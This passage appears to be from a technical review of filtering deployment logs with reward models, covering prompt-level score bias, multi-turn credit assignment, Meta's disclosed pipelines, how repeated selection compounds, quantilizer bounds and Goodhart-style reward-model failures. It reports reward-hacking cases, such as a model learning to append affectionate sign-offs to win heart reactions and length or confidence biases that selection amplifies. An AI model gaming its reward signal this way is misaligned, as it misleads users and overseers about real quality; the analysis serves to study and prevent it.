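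The result also depends on the data. In HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts. In its successor, HelpSteer2, the figure is about zero, but 34 to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores lies between prompts. A threshold on HelpSteer2 would therefore favour some prompts over others for reasons that don't appear in the human ratings. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46 to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. A developer who reuses last month's threshold on a different mix of traffic may keep far more outputs than intended.

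### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to sort prompts into types and keep the highest-scoring tenth of the answers for each type. In the example, the cut-offs become 3.28 for coding and 1.28 for emotional support, and the training set has equal numbers of both. The developer has to choose the types and needs a classifier to sort the prompts. Prompts within a type still differ, since fixing one line and writing a whole program both count as coding. The rule also keeps a tenth of the answers to a type of prompt that the policy handles badly, unless the developer adds a minimum score.

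Nie and colleagues balance their data before scoring it. They remove prompts that are close in meaning to others, then sample the rest to match either the original traffic or chosen targets for language, user purpose and conversation length. They cap each chatbot character at 3% of conversations and require at least 10% to be first turns. Filtering by score can then upset these proportions, so the developer should check them again on the kept answers.

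Subtracting an estimated prompt average avoids the need for types, but one logged answer isn't enough to estimate an average, so the developer has to generate reference answers. The estimate is still noisy. If scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the average of four reference answers has a standard error of 0.5, and that of twelve has a standard error of 0.29. With four references, a fifth of the variance in the adjusted scores comes from errors in the averages, and the filter favours prompts whose average was underestimated. The estimate also depends on which model wrote the references. As the HelpSteer experiment showed, the subtraction removes real differences in quality between prompts along with the arbitrary ones.

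The third option is to take only the prompts from the log. The current policy writes several new answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This restores the within-prompt comparison the reward model was trained to make, and removes the problems of old versions and double selection. But it gives up the main saving of a log-based filter, which is that the answers already exist. Eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts means 800,000 generations and as many scores. The user's logged reaction is also much less useful, because the user was responding to a different answer.

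Resampling replaces only the last answer, so in a long conversation the earlier turns still come from the old model. Nie and colleagues found that policies imitate the style of those turns. They removed emojis from everything the reward model read, but the policy's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Recent logs reduce the mismatch between the earlier turns and the model being trained. In a live test, a model trained with reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's traffic raised depth of user engagement by 10.6% compared with one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

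A developer can also train the reward model to give scores that are comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers in a comparison to respond to the same prompt. It argues that answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which can make annotators' choices more reliable. This assumes that quality can be placed on one scale, but an annotator might struggle to say whether a tax answer is better than a poem.

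Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used absolute ratings instead. They trained one reward model with 1.7 billion parameters to match each prompt's average human rating as well as the differences between its answers, and another to match only the differences. When each model kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers the first model selected were rated 0.12 points higher. The first model was slightly worse at ordering answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 75.3% against 76.1%. The standard benchmarks for reward models measure that within-prompt accuracy, so a developer who relies on them can choose the wrong model for filtering a log.

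### What to score in a long conversation

A deployment log might contain a conversation about a crashing program. The assistant first asks which version of the software the user has. After the user replies, it suggests a fix that fails. The user complains, the assistant suggests a fix that works, and the user says thank you. The developer can score the clarifying question, the wrong answer and the right answer in three ways.

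| Unit of scoring | What the reward model reads | What the developer trains on | Credit for the clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | The conversation up to and including the answer | That answer | Only for how good the question looks in itself |
| One answer with the next message | The same, plus the user's reply | That answer | For the user's reply, but not for the later success |
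| Whole transcript | The entire conversation | Every answer in a kept conversation | The same as for the right fix and the wrong one |

In each case the training loss covers only the assistant's words, and earlier turns serve as context. If the score depended on the user's next message, the developer has to leave that message out of the training context, because the deployed model won't have it when it answers.

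Most published systems score one answer at a time. Han and colleagues trained a model that reads up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt and the answer. Nie and colleagues likewise treat the earlier conversation as fixed and optimize only the final response. Scoring answers individually is simple, and a bad early answer doesn't disqualify a good later one, but an early answer gets no credit for making a good outcome possible.

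Training labels from users can make this worse. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer but not to an early clarifying question. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored wordy answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the model learned to score those highly too.

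The user's next message can reveal an error that the reward model would miss, such as code that didn't run. But the last answer in a conversation has no next message, and about 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations consist of a single exchange. A user who stops replying may have been satisfied or may have given up. A reply isn't always a good sign either. One of Nie and colleagues' signals is the probability that the user continues within ten minutes, but the user in the example continued after the wrong fix in order to complain.

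Scoring the whole transcript gives the clarifying question and the wrong fix the same credit for the eventual success, because a single score can't distinguish between them. If the developer keeps this conversation, a third of the answers it adds to the training set are wrong fixes. Training only on the last answer avoids this but loses the clarifying question.

In *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, Zhang (2025) compared turn scores with whole-conversation scores on bots that find hotels, trains and attractions. Each method refined the same bot with 30 real conversations. The figures are percentages of test dialogues in which the bot supplied everything the user asked for.

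| Bot | Attractions | Trains | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 33.0 | 54.6 | 29.5 |
| Whole-conversation reward | 34.0 | 55.1 | 30.0 |
| Turn-level reward | 36.0 | 60.1 | 33.5 |

Turn-level scoring did better in all three, even though the whole-conversation method also used some human feedback. But the two reward models were trained differently. Zhang had pre-trained the turn-level one on 22,825 dialogues, which may explain part of its advantage.

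### Published pipelines and their filters

Zhang used artificial examples to train a reward model to recognize bad turns. Zhang studied 200 conversations between people and bots, identified five common faults, and reproduced them in existing dialogues. Some examples repeated the previous response, and others left out part of the requested information. The model gave each logged turn +1 or −1 as the reward for REINFORCE, so the bot learned from bad turns as well as good ones. After a first round on 45 simulated conversations, a second round with 20 real ones raised the restaurant bot's success rate from 44.5% to 52.0%. The share of dialogues in which it named a suitable restaurant stayed at 75%.

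Jin and colleagues worked with open-ended conversations from WildChat. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept only the user messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new assistant turns. When a user's message corrected an answer, the model rewrote its answer accordingly, and the rewrite and the original became a preference pair. The researchers then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. A pair had to pass four tests:

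- The rewrite's reward-model score was no lower than the original's.
- The original answer had a length of at least 1,878 (Jin and colleagues give no unit).
- The original's score was at least −1.
- The two scores differed by no more than 1.

An original scoring −0.5 and a rewrite scoring 0.3 would pass the score tests. With the same original, a rewrite scoring 1.2 would fail because the gap is too wide. An original scoring −1.4 would fail whatever the rewrite's score. These limits are a way to judge the prompt by its answers. Jin and colleagues reason that unclear prompts tend to produce short, poor answers, and that a large gap often means the prompt allowed several interpretations.

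Most of the improvement came from the filter. An AI judge compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones on held-out conversations, taking into account what each user seemed to like. The starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the trained model won 54.9% when given a summary of the user's preferences. Without quality filtering, the gain was only 2.5 points.

A second version needed no corrections from users. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model given a summary of the user's preferences picked the best and worst for DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.9% to 77.9%, compared with 77.0% when the reward model did not use the user's preferences. In both versions, fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did worse than DPO. This is some evidence that keeping and imitating only the preferred answers discards useful information, at least when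 each rejected answer has a better counterpart for the same prompt.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses the opposite rule for score gaps. Its experiments took prompts from WildChat, generated two answers to each with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference, on the grounds that similar answers teach little. Nie and colleagues also prefer prompts whose answers vary widely in score, which they treat as a sign of difficulty. A large gap can come from an ambiguous prompt or a hard one, and none of these three papers compares the two rules on the same data.

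Using two leading reward models to score answers gave mixed results. On InFoBench, a test of detailed open-ended instructions, the model rose from 78.1% to 82.0% with one reward model and 83.5% with the other, but on IFEval it fell from 77.3% to 76.0% with both. Scoring each answer against a checklist written for its prompt gave 84.1% on InFoBench and 78.6% on IFEval. General reward models seem to have missed some of the exact requirements that a checklist spells out, and a developer who filters logs with a general reward model can expect similar gaps.

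The self-distillation method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses no reward model. For each token of a logged answer, it computes

A = log π(token | conversation, user's next message) − log π(token | conversation)

where both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. If a token had a probability of 0.4 and this drops to 0.1 once the model has seen the user's complaint, A is log 0.25, or −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, A stays close to zero and little changes. The method can therefore penalize a needless introduction and reinforce the rest of the same answer, which a filter that keeps or drops whole answers can't do.

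The experiments used 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which provided about 50,000 answers with a following user message.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat sample | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
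| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |

The larger model improved only modestly, but it did so with the same source of old answers that greatly harmed Qwen3-4B under plain fine-tuning. WildFeedback contains the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations in which users complained, corrected the model or gave other feedback. A top-fraction filter would discard many of these, so the two methods learn from largely different parts of a log. The smaller model got worse at mathematics and coding, possibly because it was less able to use the users' messages.

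### What Meta has disclosed about production conversations

The two accounts from Meta describe using a reward model to select new model-written answers to prompts logged from real traffic. Nie and colleagues cover 15 versions of the models behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each logged prompt, their procedure chooses a suitable model from a pool that includes 405-billion-parameter models Meta doesn't deploy. That model writes k answers, and the highest-scoring one enters the training set if its score is at least τ. The developers rebuild this set from recent traffic for every new version.

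The main score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The ranking also uses predictions of whether users will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The developers compare accepted and rejected answers for differences in length, formatting and emoji use to check whether the filter is selecting for style. They mix the selected answers with safety data, examples that correct known failures and the original Llama 3.1 fine-tuning data, then continue with DPO and reinforcement learning.

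Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests with randomly assigned users. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them. With version 12, the exception, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, even though its answers beat the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons by the reward model for user traffic. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization during reinforcement learning. Engagement is only a proxy for what is good for users, so the gains from the other seven versions don't show that true reward rose.

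Han and colleagues applied their heart-emoji model to Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Only about 0.1% of answers received a heart, so they raised the share of positive examples to 10% in a training set of one million. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with repeated best-of-4 selection and a KL penalty, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the heart score raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases. With too much weight on hearts, the model began adding closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

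These papers leave out much of what another developer would need. Nie and colleagues don't give values for k or τ, the proportions of the training mixture, or the number of prompts that pass the filter. Han and colleagues report only relative changes in heart reactions, not the actual rates. Neither paper says whether the answers users originally saw had already been chosen by best-of-n selection. Both combine selection with other kinds of training or several reward models, and neither reports a live test with the reward-model filter switched off. The published engagement gains therefore can't be attributed to the filter alone.

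## How selection adds up over several rounds

Meta rebuilt its training set from recent traffic for every new version of its chatbots, so each filter was applied to outputs from a policy that earlier filters had already changed. We can calculate how much selection builds up if we make five simplifying assumptions. The developer uses the same reward model in every round and ranks answers only against others to the same prompt. Scores are continuous, so no two answers tie. The fine-tuned policy reproduces the distribution of the kept answers exactly, and the training set contains no anchor data.

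### What one round costs

For a given prompt, let F be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than the answer in question.

Top-fraction filtering keeps the answers with F above 1 − q. The new policy gives each of them 1/q times its old probability and never gives the others. Since this ratio is the same for every kept answer, its average logarithm is

KL = log(1/q)

Keeping the top tenth costs 2.3 nats, and keeping the top hundredth costs 4.6.

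With best-of-n, the winner scores below a given answer only if all n draws do, which has probability F^n. Differentiating F^n gives the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, n · F^(n−1). The average logarithm of that ratio over the winners is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. Keeping the top quarter also selects one answer in four but gives the full 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 changes the policy less because it still selects a mediocre answer when the other three draws are worse. It makes a median answer half as likely, whereas a top-quarter filter removes it.

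Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the best-of-n formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an answer, as with long answers and small n. It overestimates the divergence for short answers and heavy selection. For example, if the highest-scoring answer started with a probability of 1%, best-of-1,024 would pick it almost every time. The true divergence would be about log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the formula would give 5.9.

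### Several rounds equal one much stricter round

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single round of training on best-of-n answers can make the policy at most as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting model. Improving the policy beyond that requires more rounds.

After one round of top-fraction filtering, all the policy's answers lie in the starting model's top fraction q. A second round keeps the top fraction q of those, which leaves the starting model's top q², and t rounds leave the top q^t. For best-of-n, let F be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. After one round, the share of the policy's answers that score below it is F^n, because all n draws must score below it. After a second round the share is (F^n)^n, or F^(n²), the same as if the best of n² answers had been kept from the starting model. After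 t rounds, the policy matches best-of-(n^t).

| Rounds | Top 10% each time equals keeping | KL in nats | Best-of-4 each time equals | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 10% | 2.3 | best-of-4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | top 1% | 4.6 | best-of-16 | 1.8 |
| 3 | top 0.1% | 6.9 | best-of-64 | 3.2 |
| 4 | top 0.01% | 9.2 | best-of-256 | 4.5 |
| 5 | top 0.001% | 11.5 | best-of-1,024 | 5.9 |

Under top-fraction filtering, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is the sum of the divergences from each round, but under best-of-4 it is larger than that sum. Each best-of-4 round moves the policy 0.64 nats from the previous one, which sums to 3.2 nats over five rounds, yet the final policy is 5.9 nats from the start. The total is larger because later rounds favour answers that earlier rounds had already made more likely, so each round eventually adds almost log 4, or 1.39 nats.

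Repeated rounds also reach extreme selection with far fewer answers. Best-of-1,024 in one step takes 1,024 answers per prompt, while five rounds of best-of-4 take 20. The largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues used n = 60,000, which is about 10 nats. Eight rounds of best-of-4 reach best-of-65,536 with 32 answers per prompt. A developer who would hesitate to apply that much selection at once could reach it through eight routine updates.

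The win rate against the starting model is a poor measure of how far repeated selection has moved the model. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n answer outscores a fresh answer from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Under best-of-4, this limit is 80% after one round, 94% after two and 99.9% after five. The last three rounds hardly change the win rate, but they account for more than two-thirds of the KL divergence from the starting model. After five rounds, even an answer at the 99th percentile of the starting model's reward scores is about 28 times less likely than it was at the start.

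In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a news-summarization model to produce best-of-n answers directly. The proxy score levelled off in single-stage runs with n between 4 and 16, but kept rising over repeated rounds with n = 2 or n = 4. At the same KL divergence, answers from both kinds of run ranked about equally high, as the identity predicts. Because the training combined imitation with a policy gradient, the result may not fully apply to plain fine-tuning.

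Sampling in proportion to the exponentiated score also accumulates over rounds. With a large pool of candidates, t rounds with parameter β have the same effect as one round with β/t. Repeated curation therefore amounts to KL-regularized reinforcement learning with a penalty that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

### Fixed thresholds stop selecting

In an earlier example, a tenth of the starting model's answers scored above 0.7. If the developer trains only on those, every answer from the next model scores above 0.7 under the assumptions above. Later rounds with the same filter remove nothing, so the divergence from the starting model stays at 2.3 nats.

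Selection resumes when the threshold is raised. If 1% of the starting model's answers score above 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 keeps a tenth of the new policy's answers and brings the total KL divergence from the starting model to 4.6 nats. Filtering the starting model's answers at 0.9 would have produced the same divergence. The final policy depends only on the last threshold, and drawing fresh samples between steps only makes high-scoring answers easier to find.

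A developer can cap the total amount of selection by choosing a final threshold in advance, but not by keeping the top tenth of answers in each round. The cap varies by prompt, from 0.7 nats when half the answers pass to 4.6 nats when 1% pass, for example.

### How fast a rare behaviour can spread

Keeping the top fraction q multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1/q. Best-of-n multiplies it by at most n, because an answer can win only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability. This argument doesn't depend on how the winner is chosen. It therefore covers soft best-of-n, where a higher score raises a candidate's chance of selection but doesn't guarantee it (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*). It also covers people picking a favourite from K images, for which *Self-Consuming Generative Models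 with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives a multiplier between 0 and K.

The limits also apply to a behaviour that many different answers share. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers includes an invented customer-service number, and the reward model gives those answers its highest scores. With a top-tenth filter, the rate can rise tenfold each round, reaching 1% after four rounds. Best-of-4 needs seven rounds to exceed 1%.

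A behaviour grows this fast only if it scores extremely well. To reach 1% in four rounds, the answers with invented numbers must all rank in the top 0.01% of the starting model's answers to their prompts. An answer at the 99.5th percentile becomes 100 times as likely after two rounds of top-tenth filtering and disappears in the third. Under best-of-4, after four rounds the same answer is about 71 times as likely as it was at the start, but after five it is only 6 times as likely. A developer therefore can't assume that a behaviour that grows in the first few rounds will keep growing.

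### Quantilizers and the trusted base distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using this limit as a safety guarantee. Taylor worried that a system which maximizes an incomplete measure of value may find an extreme action whose harm the measure leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the alternative, a *quantilizer*, which picks a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base might be the actions a person would plausibly take.

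A quantilizer takes each action with at most 1/q times its base probability, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base. This factor is 10 when q = 0.1 and 100 when q = 0.01. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) implements quantilizing as imitation of the highest-scoring demonstrations, which is the same as one round of top-fraction filtering.

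Carey's guarantee is that if the proxy score never understates true reward, and overstates it by k on average under the base distribution, then the average true reward of the selected answers is at least their average proxy score minus k/q. The table below assumes that k = 0.05 and that the starting model's proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rounds at 10% | Average proxy score | Largest possible average overstatement | Guaranteed true reward |
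|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5 | −2.33 |
| 3 | 3.37 | 50 | −46.63 |

One round is certain to improve on the starting model. After two rounds, the guaranteed true reward is lower than the starting model's, because the proxy score rises by less than one point while the possible overstatement grows tenfold. This guarantee assumes the worst case, in which all the overstatement falls on the selected answers. The actual change in true reward depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed.

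Each round's output becomes the base for the next round. A filter that keeps the top tenth of outputs does at most ten times the harm of the previous round's policy. But the developer's reason for trust applied to the starting model, and relative to that model the bound after t rounds of keeping a fraction q is 1/q^t, or 1,000 after three rounds at 10%. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* stresses that one must be able to sample from the base distribution many times without getting a harmful output. A commenter there suggests feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its standard for a good result gradually rises, but is unsure whether this would be safer than asking for an exceptional result directly. Under Taylor's bound it is no safer, since four rounds at 10% and one round at 0.01% both allow a 10,000-fold increase in harm. Small steps do, however, let the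 developer inspect the policy between rounds.

The bound can also weaken within a single conversation. If each of three successive answers is drawn from the top tenth of its candidates, a harmful sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely as it would be without selection. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey tested single rounds on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward. Quantilizers outperformed reinforcement learning on the true objective in all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01.

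### What changes when the assumptions fail

Fine-tuning rarely makes the policy fully match the kept data. If half its answers still come from the old distribution after each round, a filter that keeps the top tenth multiplies the best answers' probability by 5.5 per round instead of 10, and by 166 instead of 1,000 over three rounds. A fixed threshold keeps removing answers for more rounds, because some still fail it. If 10% pass at first, 55% pass after one round and about 78% after two. In the summarization experiments by Sessa and colleagues, imitation alone likewise raised the answers' score ranks less than the combined method did.

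When a model fits the kept answers imperfectly, selection usually slows, but rare behaviour can also exceed its limit. The model may learn a confident tone from the kept answers and use it for claims the starting model would never have made. Exact selection would leave those claims at probability zero, so the factor 1/q does not limit how often the trained model makes them. Carey lists such approximation errors among the problems that can undermine a quantilizer's guarantee.

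If a developer samples 100,000 answers and keeps 10,000, a one-in-a-million behaviour has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample at all. If a single example passes the filter, it makes up one in 10,000 of the training set, 100 times its original rate. The tenfold limit still holds on average, but one round can exceed it or lose the behaviour entirely.

The multi-round identity is also less accurate with small samples. A policy that memorized the best of four answers to a prompt would write that answer four times in the next round, so selection would have no effect. To approach best-of-1,024 with 20 answers per prompt, the model has to generalize from the best answers to other prompts. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) proves a lower bound on performance after a round of threshold filtering, and this bound rises with both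 the number of questions and the number of answers per question.

Extra rounds can lower accuracy. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports five rounds of STaR and ReST-EM with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because the models overfitted to easy examples. Both methods filter by a fixed test of correctness, so in the ideal case nothing would change after the first round.

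In the earlier example, the filter ranked a log of coding and emotional support answers as a whole, and the top tenth included only 0.2% of the support answers. A policy that fitted the filtered data exactly would make the kept support answers about 460 times as likely, even though the filter kept a tenth of the log. One round of filtering can multiply the probability of a rare behaviour by at most one divided by the pass rate for that prompt, so the limit is loosest for prompts whose answers score low.

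Adding unfiltered answers from the starting model (anchor data) to each training set slows the growth in an answer's probability. If anchor data makes up half of each set, five rounds of best-of-4 multiply that probability by at most 47.5, instead of 1,024 without it. This maximum still roughly doubles every round, and after many rounds about 46% of the policy's answers come from the very top of the score range. With best-of-4, the multiplier stops growing only if anchor data makes up more than three-quarters of each set. At 80%, it never exceeds 4. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that mixing in reference data can keep the KL divergence bounded while the average reward stays above the reference level.

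A developer can also mix probabilities instead of examples. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version that multiplies powers of the best-of-n distribution, the current policy and the starting model. With suitable exponents, repeated rounds settle at a compromise between winning comparisons and staying near the starting model. Without the mixing, only the highest-scoring answers remain. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports image-generation experiments in which a small amount of real anchor data was not enough to offset deliberately misleading choices.

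Replacing the reward model between rounds doesn't reduce the total KL divergence from the starting model under top-fraction filtering. Each round still keeps a fraction q of the current distribution, so three rounds at 10% add up to 6.9 nats whichever models do the scoring. With best-of-n, the total can be smaller. Two rounds of best-of-4 add up to 1.3 nats if the two reward models' rankings are unrelated, compared with 1.8 if they are identical. A fixed threshold starts removing answers again, because answers that passed under the old reward model may fail under the new one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) shows that when preferences change along with the model, the loop settles at a different equilibrium.

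Changing the reward model affects which behaviours grow. Suppose two rounds with the old model have raised the share of answers containing invented phone numbers from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the new model scores these answers like any others. The next filter then keeps a tenth of them and a tenth of all answers, so their share stays at one in 10,000. It falls only if the new model scores these answers lower than the rest.

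## How reward-model errors grow as selection accumulates

If training reproduces the filtered distribution exactly and the filter ranks answers within each prompt, three rounds of keeping the top 10% leave only the top 0.1% of the starting model's answers, as ranked by the reward model. The reward model's mistakes alone determine whether those answers are better than the rest.

### Independent noise

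In the simplest case, the proxy score is the true reward plus noise that has nothing to do with the answer, and both follow normal distributions. If each has an average of zero, the answers with score s have an average true reward of

E[true reward | s] = s · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so answers with a score of 2 have an average true reward of 1. The rest of their score is noise that happened to be positive. Such a reward model would still pick the better of two random answers 75% of the time, about as often as the RAFT reward model agreed with its annotators. With both variances equal to 1, filtering has these effects:

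| Rounds at 10% | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 2.38 |

Half of every gain in score is an increase in true reward, so true reward keeps rising even though the average amount by which the score overstates it almost doubles between the first round and the third. Gao and colleagues call this kind of shortfall *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

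With normal noise of this kind, average true reward never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true reward. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slope of average true reward against score is the variance of true reward among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the noise. Neither variance can be negative, so the slope can't be negative either. In the example, it is 0.5 divided by 1, or 0.5.

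Some reward-model errors don't reduce the gain from selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### When higher scores go to worse answers

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers that outscore a share u of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n picks an answer at rank u with density n · u^(n−1), so its average true reward is

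V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

After t rounds, top-fraction filtering averages Q over the top share q^t. Under either rule, more selection can lower true reward only if Q falls over some range, so that higher-scoring answers there are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues prove that V never has more turning points than Q.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper presents these as the only possibilities for best-of-n, which is correct if Q changes direction at most once.

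A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how Q can turn down. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, with acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the worst answer has so much of that feature that it gets the highest score, 0.64. The other two get 0.62 and 0.48. Since the worst answer has a probability of only 2%, score and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 under the starting model. Rounds of best-of-4 would change the policy as follows:

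| Rounds | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.640 | 0.403 |

The first round mostly replaces the middling answer with the best one, but later rounds replace the best answer with the worst, raising the reward-model score by 0.02.

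### Length and other features

Length is the best-known feature of this kind. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to raise the score with length indefinitely, even when extra words no longer help. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement achieved by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

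Reward models differ in whether they favour long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with correct solutions that were either concise or at least two to three times as long. A Llama-based model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was concise, but 56.2% when it was verbose. For a DeBERTa-based model, the figures were 49.5% and 83.7%. Repeated filtering would probably shorten answers with the Llama-based model and lengthen them with the DeBERTa-based one.

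A developer who notices that answers are getting longer can subtract a length penalty from the score, but selection may then favour another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with and without such a penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model sound more confident and become less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

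Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of old answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every old answer. The developer has to examine answers from a policy optimized against the corrected score.

### Answers unlike the reward model's training data

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that an earlier policy generated, and its accuracy on those answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on different ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward model's average error on a new policy's answers in terms of its error on the training data and a coefficient that measures how far the new answers depart from that data.

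Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the starting model π₀ is ε, and let the coefficient C be the average of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over answers from the new policy π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most ε√C. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of answers multiplies C by 10 each round. If ε is 0.1, the average error can reach 0.32 after one round, 1.0 after two and 3.2 after three.

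The limit grows by a factor of 3.2 per round, compared with 10 in the quantilizer guarantee, because an error concentrated on a few answers raises the mean square more than it raises the mean. A better selection rule can't remove this problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that every rule falls short of some better policy by at least a quarter of ε√C in some cases, where C now describes that policy.

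These are worst cases, and the error doesn't always grow. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small Qwen model trained for 100 steps against a judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, even though the policy's answers changed. The experimenters could measure this gap on all 25,600 samples because the task had an answer key, which developers usually don't have when they filter open-ended conversations.

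### Errors that are larger for bad answers

Normally distributed noise in the scores can also make true reward fall if the size of the noise depends on answer quality. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are right. The right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. A right answer outscores a wrong one 73% of the time. Keeping the top-scoring tenth raises the share of right answers from 50% to 72%, but four more rounds, each keeping the top tenth of the remaining answers by the same scores, lower it to 67%, 55%, 40% and 24%.

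As selection becomes more extreme, the wider spread of the wrong answers' scores comes to matter more than the higher mean of the right answers' scores. An answer needs a score of about 4.8 to survive the fourth round, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean for right answers but only 3.7 for wrong ones.

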